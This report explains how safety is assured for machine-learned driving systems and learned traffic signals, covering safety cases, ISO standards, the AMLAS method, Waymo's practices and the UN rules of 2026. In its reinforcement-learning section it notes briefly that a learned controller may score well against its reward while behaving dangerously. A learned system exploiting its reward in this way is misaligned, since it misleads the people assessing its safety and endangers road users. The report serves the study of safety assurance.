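# Safety assurance of machine-learned driving and traffic control in cities

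## Learned control on city streets and why ordinary software assurance does not fit it

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that a machine is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers have mature ways of doing this for software that people write line by line, but these methods are hard to apply to driverless cars. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. In today's robotaxis, much of that software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Some traffic signals now work in a similar way. Waymo, the industry's leader, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10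 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

### From the kerb to the brake pedal

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a crossing where a woman with a pushchair stands at the kerb, half hidden by a parked van. The automated driving system (ADS) repeats four steps many times a second. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, in this case the van, the woman and the pushchair. Prediction estimates where each could be a few seconds from now, given that the woman may wait or step out. Planning picks a path and a speed, here a gentle slowdown. Control converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

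Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which the first three steps are learned. One network fuses the sensor readings, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates candidate trajectories for the car. A slower model, trained to interpret images with the help of language, provides cues about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed trajectory. Control does not require learning, because long-established feedback methods can keep a car on a given path. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes control as one of the better settled parts of automated driving.

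Engineers call a design with separate steps modular. It helps with assurance because people can inspect what one step passes to the next. If the car fails to slow for the woman, someone can check whether she was on the object list. Fixed interfaces also let developers verify and upgrade one module without verifying the whole car again, provided the module meets its specification.

An end-to-end model replaces separate modules with one learned model that turns sensor input into a planned path or a control command. Ullrich and colleagues give three arguments for this design. Errors no longer compound from module to module, no information is lost at the interfaces, and training optimizes for good driving rather than for intermediate results such as accurate boxes around pedestrians. However, end-to-end models are much harder to debug and verify, and early ones also coped worse when conditions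 differed from their training data.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a competitor's view, and Waymo's accompanying blog post contains no test results to support it. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with a 15-year head start.

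The two camps are also closer than they appear in the argument. Waymo trains its model end to end, so corrections during training adjust every part, but the model still represents objects and road layouts explicitly at an intermediate stage. Axios says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, whereas Ullrich and colleagues class Tesla's and Wayve's systems as hybrids that keep some internal structure. For assurance, the label matters less than whether the system produces anything between camera input and steering output that a person or an independent check can compare with the actual street.

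A traffic signal controller has a smaller job than a self-driving car. It decides which set of compatible movements gets the green light next, and for how long. Under a fixed timetable, an engineer sets these times in advance from traffic counts, perhaps 40 seconds for the main road and 25 for the side street, with another plan for the morning peak. Anyone can read the plan and object to it. A learned controller instead chooses the next phase from live measurements such as queue lengths. It learns its policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, against a score such as total waiting time. Nobody can tell from reading that policy how long a pedestrian on the side street will wait. Ordinary logic beneath the learned controller can still forbid conflicting greens and enforce minimum crossing times, so the learned part can do far less harm than it could in a car.

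### Levels, limits and distant helpers

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts features into six levels by the role left to the human. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both while a human constantly supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task, but somebody must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, doesn't need that person. When it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, called a mitigated risk condition or, in older texts, a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system can do the same with no limits on where and when it drives.

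A level describes who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it, and lawmakers have misread this. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports a week of discussion among safety engineers at Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre. Participants complained that policy had treated risk as rising with each level, when they thought it was highest at the middle levels.

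A Level 4 system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A robotaxi's ODD may include most of a city at night. Traditional engineering could rely on a pilot or driver to stay within such limits. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has to enforce them itself, including when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny.

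In remote assistance, a human elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. A car might stop for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looking through its cameras might see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. In remote driving, a human steers and brakes in real time. Koopman and Widen count such support as part of the system under assessment, which seems right because bad advice about the bag can also hurt someone.

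### What conventional assurance relies on

For an emergency brake with hand-written software, a specification states when the brake must act and how fast. Engineers split that requirement into smaller ones and trace each to particular lines of code and particular tests. A reviewer reads the code. If the brake fails, the same conditions normally reproduce the failure, so someone can find the faulty line, repair it and rerun the tests. As Troubitsyna and colleagues explain, this process relies on fault models, which are validated theories of how hardware and software go wrong. Engineers use them to decide what to control and what to test. Hardware obeys physical laws and written software obeys logical ones, but no comparable theory exists yet for learned models.

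The first problem is the lack of a complete written specification. Nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, so developers collect labelled images to stand in for the missing rules. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* how assumptions about the task end up in the training data and the model's architecture, while assumptions about where the system may operate end up in the test data. This makes omissions very hard to spot. A reviewer may notice that a document never mentions construction workers, but it is much harder to notice that millions of images include too few people in yellow clothing. Koopman and Widen warn that a model trained on such images might fail to recognise a worker in yellow as a person.

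Traceability fails at the same point. "Detect people who are directing traffic" is a good requirement, but it cannot be traced to any identifiable part of a neural network, because the network's calculations use patterns of pixels rather than the engineer's concepts. Code review is no more effective. A reviewer can read the code, but it mostly describes multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned weights.

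Learned software also fails differently from ordinary software. A pedestrian detector may recognise a woman at the kerb in one camera frame and miss her in the next because the light has changed. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, but there may be no faulty line of code to correct. An estimate of one missed pedestrian in 100,000, for example, holds only for pedestrians like those in the test set.

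So the developer gathers more pictures of people with pushchairs and retrains the model. Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for cyclists and traffic cones, so the fix may also change its behaviour in unrelated situations. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in their 2024 survey that such fine-tuning in effect respecifies the system and makes earlier validation obsolete. Developers therefore cannot validate a general-purpose model once and then safely build on it. The move to fewer, larger models makes this problem worse. Waymo describes its early collection of small specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale, which may well be true, but an error in a dedicated pedestrian detector was at least confined to that module.

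Deriving several components from one large model could also give them the same blind spots. Waymo derives its driving model, its simulator and its automated "Critic", which grades the driving, from one foundation model. The company says that without a good Critic the driver would be "grading its own homework", but a Critic that shares the driver's blind spots could miss its errors. The Dagstuhl participants cautioned against claiming that components are diverse without proof that they are sufficiently dissimilar, and this caution applies to Waymo's driver and Critic.

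Safety is a property of the whole system, and engineers have long built reliable systems out of unreliable parts by surrounding them with checks. The same approach might work for learned components, but it requires knowing how often the parts fail and whether they fail together, and both are uncertain for learned components. The checks may involve learning too. Waymo's validation layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law, but the company describes it as AI-based, so assuring the checker raises some of the same difficulties.

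### What makes cities hard

The main difficulty in assuring safety on city streets is that each kind of hazard is rare. Koopman and Widen describe the hazards as heavy-tailed, meaning that there are very many kinds and a car seldom meets any one of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were 10,000 kinds of hazard that the developer had not foreseen, and a car met each kind once in 100 million miles on average, it would meet an unforeseen hazard about once every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about 100 of these hazards, nearly all different. Fixing every one perfectly would reduce the rate of unforeseen hazards by only about 1%.

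Whether parked vehicles are likely to be hiding people depends on context. Ullrich and colleagues' 2026 review describes two scenes in which the perception system marks much the same stretch of road as free. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the other is a street with a waiting school bus outside a school that has just let out. On the street, children may appear from between the parked cars, so driving at the speed limit may be too fast. It also matters whether it is a weekday or a holiday, which a human driver would take into account without effort. School buses have since been a real difficulty for robotaxis.

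People also negotiate by gesture, as when a pedestrian waves a car on or a police officer at a crash overrules the lights. Waymo uses its language-trained model to interpret such signals, but says that models of this kind can only advise the faster system because they are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial awareness. Rules and customs differ from place to place, and roadworks change the street overnight. The incidents Koopman and Widen collected include a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete and another that hit the back half of an articulated bus because its software was tracking only the front half.

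Even stopping, the standard response when a robotaxi's software cannot interpret a situation, can be wrong, because a stopped car can delay a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody definitively showed that any of them harmed a person.

### How safe is safe enough?

The broadest of the three answers in circulation is absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context under "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves much room for judgement. Absence of unreasonable risk is the usual top claim of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written for Waymo, treats readiness for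 release as an assessment of the risk that remains. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria for readiness but concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to make the case for it.

Another answer is that the system should match a competent and careful driver. The global regulation on automated driving systems of June 2026 requires both this and the absence of unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier UN and EU rules had already linked the two requirements by calling a risk unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle.

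A careful driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The British government makes this point in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which proposes to judge whether vehicles meet the careful-driver standard by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. How to turn the standard into a test remains open. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without favouring any one method.

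The remaining answer, and the easiest to state, is that the cars should cause fewer harms than human drivers do on average. Engineers call this positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually express it in deaths, though a credible target should also cover injuries and compare the cars with human driving in the same ODD, since a national average includes roads the robotaxis never use.

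A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, this automation would cut the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. The system easily passes the test of average harm. It fails the test of the competent and careful driver, who does not kill pedestrians at twice the ordinary rate, and it is hard to imagine a city judging the risk reasonable once it noticed that pedestrians now bore most of it.

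Whichever test applies, a developer has to predict the outcome before release, and that prediction may be very uncertain. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that a decision to deploy should consider how uncertain the prediction is as well as the expected level of safety, and they doubt that numbers alone can settle the decision. In practice, developers, regulators and investigators combine several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

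| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Safety case | Do the claims and evidence add up to "safe enough for this use"? |
| Regulatory audit | Can the manufacturer back its claims, and does it manage safety properly? |
| Component tests | How often does a learned part err on data like the test set? |
| Proof and runtime monitors | Which dangerous outputs can developers rule out or block, and on what assumptions? |
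| Simulation and track tests | How does the whole vehicle behave in scenarios that someone thought to build? |
| Crash statistics | Does the fleet crash less than human drivers on comparable roads? |
| Field trials of signals | Does a learned controller improve real traffic without adding danger? |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong in this event, and could it happen again? |
| Interpretability | Why did the model produce this output? |

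## Safety cases and the standards behind them

Before a driverless car enters service, somebody has to judge from all this evidence whether it is safe enough. The usual tool is a safety case, which approval authorities increasingly require. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians at crossings". Evidence might be a test report or a hazard analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

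Engineers split the top claim into smaller ones until a test result or an analysis can support each of them directly. They often draw the claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to British rules of the 1980s that required operators of hazardous chemical sites to explain in writing how they controlled the risks.

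The arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. If a detector finds 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians in test images, a reviewer could accept the figure and still doubt that the detector will do as well in a city. The evidence can also stop supporting the conclusion later, for example if electric scooters become common and their riders look unlike anyone in the test images.

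### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the relevant situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Together, these ratings determine a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below level A get the label QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough.

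*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which a life-threatening fault in a common situation is rated B if a driver can easily control it and D if control is difficult or impossible. Taking the driver out of the car can therefore raise the same fault's rating by two levels.

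ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, the camera works and the software runs as designed, but the detector misses a woman because the sun is low behind her. Developers test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

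A QM rating does not prove that a component is harmless, though some developers treat it as proof. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. Its perception software might wrongly judge a road suitable and switch the feature on. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. The hazard could still cause severe injuries, and ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed for the example that this risk was too high, so they showed a gap in procedure but did not establish how dangerous the feature is.

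ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements specific to AI in road vehicles. It covers the model's safety requirements, design, data sets, testing and monitoring in operation. A developer must also tell the wider vehicle project about any conditions in which the model falls short, so that other parts of the vehicle can compensate. ISO 26262 still covers hardware faults and conventional software bugs.

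UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case, including the company's safety culture, tools and plans for monitoring the fleet. Much of it consists of prompts like "Have you considered this?" It prescribes no particular design and sets no acceptable crash rate. Conformity therefore shows that a developer has addressed the right topics, but people can still dispute whether its risk target is adequate. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommend combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which focuses on the design and testing of the automated driving system.

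### Deriving requirements for a pedestrian detector

These standards leave developers to work out the safety argument for each learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for doing so, in which each stage produces a piece of the argument and the evidence for it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to build a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, follows much the same steps under ISO/PAS 8800. Its example is about stop signs, but the reasoning also applies to pedestrian detection.

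The first stage, scoping, establishes what the component must achieve and where. SMIRK operates on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: the detector might miss a pedestrian, or it might report one who is not there and make the car brake ("ghost braking"). Either could be fatal. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian it has missed but cannot counteract sudden ghost braking. In a robotaxi, nobody on board could correct either error.

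In the second stage, engineers turn the hazard into requirements that they can test on a model. Following Hawkins's reasoning for stop signs, they would take the number of missed pedestrians that the vehicle-level analysis allows over a given distance and divide it by the number of pedestrians a car is likely to encounter over that distance. This gives the acceptable chance of missing any one person. Because the detector sees each person in many video frames, the engineers next work out how many correct frames the car needs before it will brake. They then use the top speed and the worst braking conditions to work out how far away the car must detect the person. For stop signs, Hawkins arrived at a requirement of correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

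SMIRK's detector must recognise a pedestrian once the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in that time, which is within the 80-metre range set in the requirements. The detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it must also detect the pedestrian in at least four frames.

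These numbers should be checked against each other, because a detector that misses 7% of frames, with each miss independent, will satisfy the five-frame condition in only about 96% of sequences. To reach 99%, it would have to miss only about 3% of frames. Real misses are also likely to cluster, for instance when glare hides someone for half a second. Clustered misses are more dangerous because the next frame does not correct the error.

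The link between the 93% figure and the hazard is weaker than it looks. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance, then checked through a feasibility analysis and system tests that it worked for SMIRK. This is reasonable for a simulated demonstrator, but a robotaxi developer would have to explain why 93%, rather than 99%, makes the risk to pedestrians acceptable.

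A model must also satisfy robustness requirements, which define the variation it must handle. SMIRK must recognise people whatever their size and appearance, two conditions that the team added only after reviewers inspected the draft. However, the requirement covers only people who are upright, so a perfect test score would give no evidence about the safety of someone who has fallen in the road.

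### From training data to the finished car

The third stage concerns data, which Hawkins and colleagues want to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a pedestrian detector, completeness includes covering every angle and walking speed in the ODD. Accuracy includes rules for labelling, such as where to mark the position of a person half hidden by a van. Borg and colleagues linked each data requirement to the safety requirements it served, then generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures. They used different figures for training, internal testing and final verification, so a child and a road worker appeared only in the final test. This is a good test of whether the model has merely memorised its training figures, but eight figures are very few, and the simulator had no girls or female road workers.

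Checking the data also produces evidence. In Hawkins's example, the car was to drive in Britain but about 52,000 images came from German roads, so the developers removed from the data any signs that Britain does not use. They also found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. The safety case must then also support the claim that synthetic rain affects a detector in the same way as real rain.

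The fourth stage, model learning, yields a trained model and a log of the choices behind it. One choice for SMIRK was the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian. Lowering it makes the detector miss fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448, which kept false detections to about one per thousand images in their validation data. They concluded that the whole team must agree on the formula for selecting a model, because it determines how many missed pedestrians the team will accept to avoid a false alarm.

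In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the model test it on data not used in its development. Engineers from another company in the SMIRK project led this work. They planned separate results for distant, running and partly visible pedestrians, and for men, women and children, because an average can hide a group that the detector often misses.

Verification data should also include unusually hard cases. Hawkins's stop-sign detector met its requirement until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the scale used in the test. This result supports a claim about driving in fog only if someone can show what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and that fog in the ODD will stay below that density.

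The last stage, deployment, tests the model as part of the vehicle. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that a car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, which could perform worse than the verified one. They therefore repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

For SMIRK, there were 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle. Borg and colleagues selected 25 so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, and repeated them with small random variations. This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two conditions, but it may miss a fault that requires three, such as a child running far from the car. They also had to switch off SMIRK's check for unfamiliar inputs when an object was within 10 metres, because the check was highly unreliable at close range.

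AMLAS prescribes 34 documents, data sets and other items for a single component. Borg and colleagues found that the resulting safety case was large even for one detector on an almost empty country road. A robotaxi has several learned components and a much more complicated ODD, so its full safety case may be too large for any one reviewer to hold in mind.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

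AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. Many learned traffic signals instead use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to this kind of learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, and call the result AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the third stage. The system generates its own experience, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. Instead, the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.

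If a system is trained in a simulator, the data requirements apply to the simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics and cover the intended environment. The developer also records the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. A system may learn to score well while behaving dangerously, and engineers can use this record to help trace such behaviour to its cause.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 similar trials and another 250 that began close to the obstacle.

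| Result | Requirement | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Verifiers' trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every general test but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, which is a good reason to let a separate team choose some of the tests. The drop to 57.6% could be chance, since the margin of error with 250 trials is about six percentage points. The time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence. Even the passing figures for that time don't show that every mission met the requirement, because the requirement limits the time on each mission while the tests report an average. A vehicle that averages 16 steps in an unsafe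 zone could still spend 40 there on some missions.

### How Waymo uses a safety case

Waymo's published approach divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle's hardware and the structure of its systems, and the behavioural layer covers how the car drives. The operational layer covers problems in running a service, which may involve remote staff and passengers as well as the car. A pedestrian detector matters mostly to the behavioural layer, but a dirty camera or bad advice from a remote assistant could cause the same collision as a detector that misses a pedestrian.

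The safety case supports a decision about a particular software release, which Waymo structures around twelve readiness criteria. A low predicted crash rate is not enough on its own. Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case by examining whether the criteria are sufficient and whether the methods behind the evidence are trustworthy. After release, road data can raise or lower the company's confidence in its predictions.

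Waymo's method is more demanding than checking a list of standards, and it allows for the possibility that a prediction made before release is wrong. But Waymo's publications describe the method and not the full safety case for a given release, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not whether the evidence met them.

### Bias and hidden assumptions

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that many car developers still write the safety argument after the other work is complete. The argument then tends to follow the evidence the developers happen to have. Loba and colleagues link this bias to severe incidents in aviation. They recommend developing the argument alongside the car from the start, so that developers notice a missing test while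 there is still time to run it or change the design.

Developers who start a safety case early still want it to succeed, so Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires them to look for reasons why their own claims might be false, called defeaters. One defeater for a pedestrian detector might be that its training images include nobody in a wheelchair. The developer must either refute the defeater with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk.

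Assurance 2.0 also uses "side claims" to justify individual steps in the reasoning, which helps when an argument depends on an easily overlooked assumption. In Hawkins's example, the developers started with a network from a driverless truck because they considered its driving scenes similar enough to the car's. That may be true, but the example includes no measurement of the similarity. A side claim would state the assumption explicitly so that a reviewer could challenge it.

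The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right doubt. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Warwick and the driverless-car company Wayve, lists confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. It proposes a systematic search through each phase of development, considering people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in turn. This should reduce omissions, but a team can fill in every heading and still fail to think of the relevant hazard.

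AMLAS has a related weakness, which its documents state. It assumes that the vehicle-level safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. If the hazard analysis never considered people lying in the road, the detector can pass all six stages and the vehicle can still run over someone lying there. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed hazards that the initial analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

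### Can reviewers find the flaws?

The developer normally supplies most of the evidence in a safety case, so UL 4600 provides for independent assessment. Wagner (2026) writes in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped. Wagner's method compares a developer's argument with cases that others have already reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied it to cases from several developers.

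Comparing a safety case with an earlier one is a quick way to find missing topics. But if every developer and assessor uses the same template, a hazard missing from the template may be missing from every case. One of the reference cases, the Open Autonomy Safety Case, comes from Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers and for which Wagner co-wrote the 2024 framework. The company has valuable experience, but it also has an interest in wide use of its template.

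The most direct way to measure reviewers' performance would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many they catch. None of the safety-case studies described above did this. Borg and colleagues came closest by estimating the total number of problems in SMIRK's requirements from the overlap between separate reviewers' findings. For example, if one reviewer finds 10 problems and another finds 8, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20, of which they have found 14. The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to spot, so it is likely to underestimate the number of subtle ones.

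The published AMLAS-RL example wrongly compares an average with a limit that applies to each mission. It also appears to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, one of its formal requirements is that the vehicle must crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make clear that this is an error in the write-up, but a reader could easily miss it. Mistakes would be even easier to miss in the safety case for a robotaxi, which contains far more material.

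### Keeping the case up to date

Even a sound safety case describes only one version of the software. Wagner and Carlan warn that an outdated case gives a false sense of safety. Robotaxi companies update their software often, and each retraining can change behaviour that the case relied on.

Developers can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that a claim may have become false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, measure harm or dangerous behaviour directly. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults and perception errors, give earlier warning.

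A useful leading indicator for a pedestrian detector might be how often the car first recognises a person at less than 50 metres when that person was visible from further away. If the rate exceeded the one assumed in the safety case, the developer would have to find out why and might have to take the fleet off the road in the meantime. But a leading indicator is valuable only if it predicts harm, and serious crashes are so rare that a new fleet may drive for a long time before anyone can check whether it does.

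Wagner and Carlan also propose a "live" safety case, with links to the latest test results and software that identifies which claims a change affects. This should work well when a change affects only one module. If a company retrains a large model that handles pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones together, the software might correctly flag almost every claim about perception. The company could rerun its existing tests automatically, but engineers would still have to decide whether they cover the new model's likely mistakes.

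## What approval authorities ask for

In many countries, a developer must show its safety case to an official before its robotaxis may carry passengers. This audit is valuable as evidence because an outsider checks the developer's own data, though it rarely produces much new data about how the car drives. Its value therefore depends on what the official can see, how well they understand it and whether they can refuse permission.

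Countries differ most in when this check happens. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules and the regulator steps in later if it suspects a problem. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes new UN rules intended to work under both systems.

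### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Their technical requirements are similar, but they were adopted under different treaties. One set, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval. Under this agreement, an authority in one country approves a vehicle type, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval.

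Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. No authority can approve a car directly under GTR 26. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the process in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). After WP.29 votes for a global regulation, each country is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, but a country may decline if it gives written reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

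The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. UN News had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

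An authority applying these rules assesses the company as well as the car. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, with procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may accept a risk and learning from mistakes. According to Sidley, the system must cover every stage from development to service on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. If a test driver reported that the car braked late for a woman with a pushchair, an auditor could ask who investigated, who approved the fix, and whether anyone checked for the same fault in other situations.

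The manufacturer must also validate the car through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that each method is credible. A million simulated miles are weak evidence that the car can handle hidden pedestrians if the simulation never includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. A late amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. If the authority doubts the results, it may demand a demonstration or more tests.

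The safety case brings this evidence together. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report what goes wrong. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each car must also carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), so that investigators can later find out what the system was doing.

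The requirements for the driving itself are broad and set no numerical limits. Sidley quotes one provision that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and another that the system should try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. An authority that receives a figure like SMIRK's 93% detection accuracy therefore has to decide whether the argument behind it is convincing, and two competent authorities could disagree.

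This matters more because an approval granted in one country can apply in another. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A city may therefore have robotaxis that only a foreign authority has examined, using evidence about foreign streets.

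Vehicle cybersecurity rules already partly address this problem. At least 14 days before granting a first approval, an authority uploads information to a shared database, and other authorities can comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A similar exchange for driving systems would let authorities in a country with unusual roads raise doubts before the cars arrived.

### How much an audit can establish

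In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper on mismatches within Regulation 185. According to a summary in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, the paper found that some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. An auditor could therefore complete every assessment in the regulation without checking every requirement.

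Officials are writing guidance to help authorities apply the rules consistently. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation 185 could take effect several weeks before the guidance does.

Some of the proposed changes to the guidance would also make the audit less demanding. One draft said a management system should ensure "effective communication channels" about safety. A proposal in July shifted the focus to whether such channels exist. Another dropped the expectation that companies actively develop staff competence through structured training, and focused instead on whether they have and maintain training plans. The new wording is easier to audit consistently, since an auditor can confirm in minutes that a training plan exists. But a regulator would also want to know if a company's engineers ignore the plan, however good it is.

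### Learned components and the next phase

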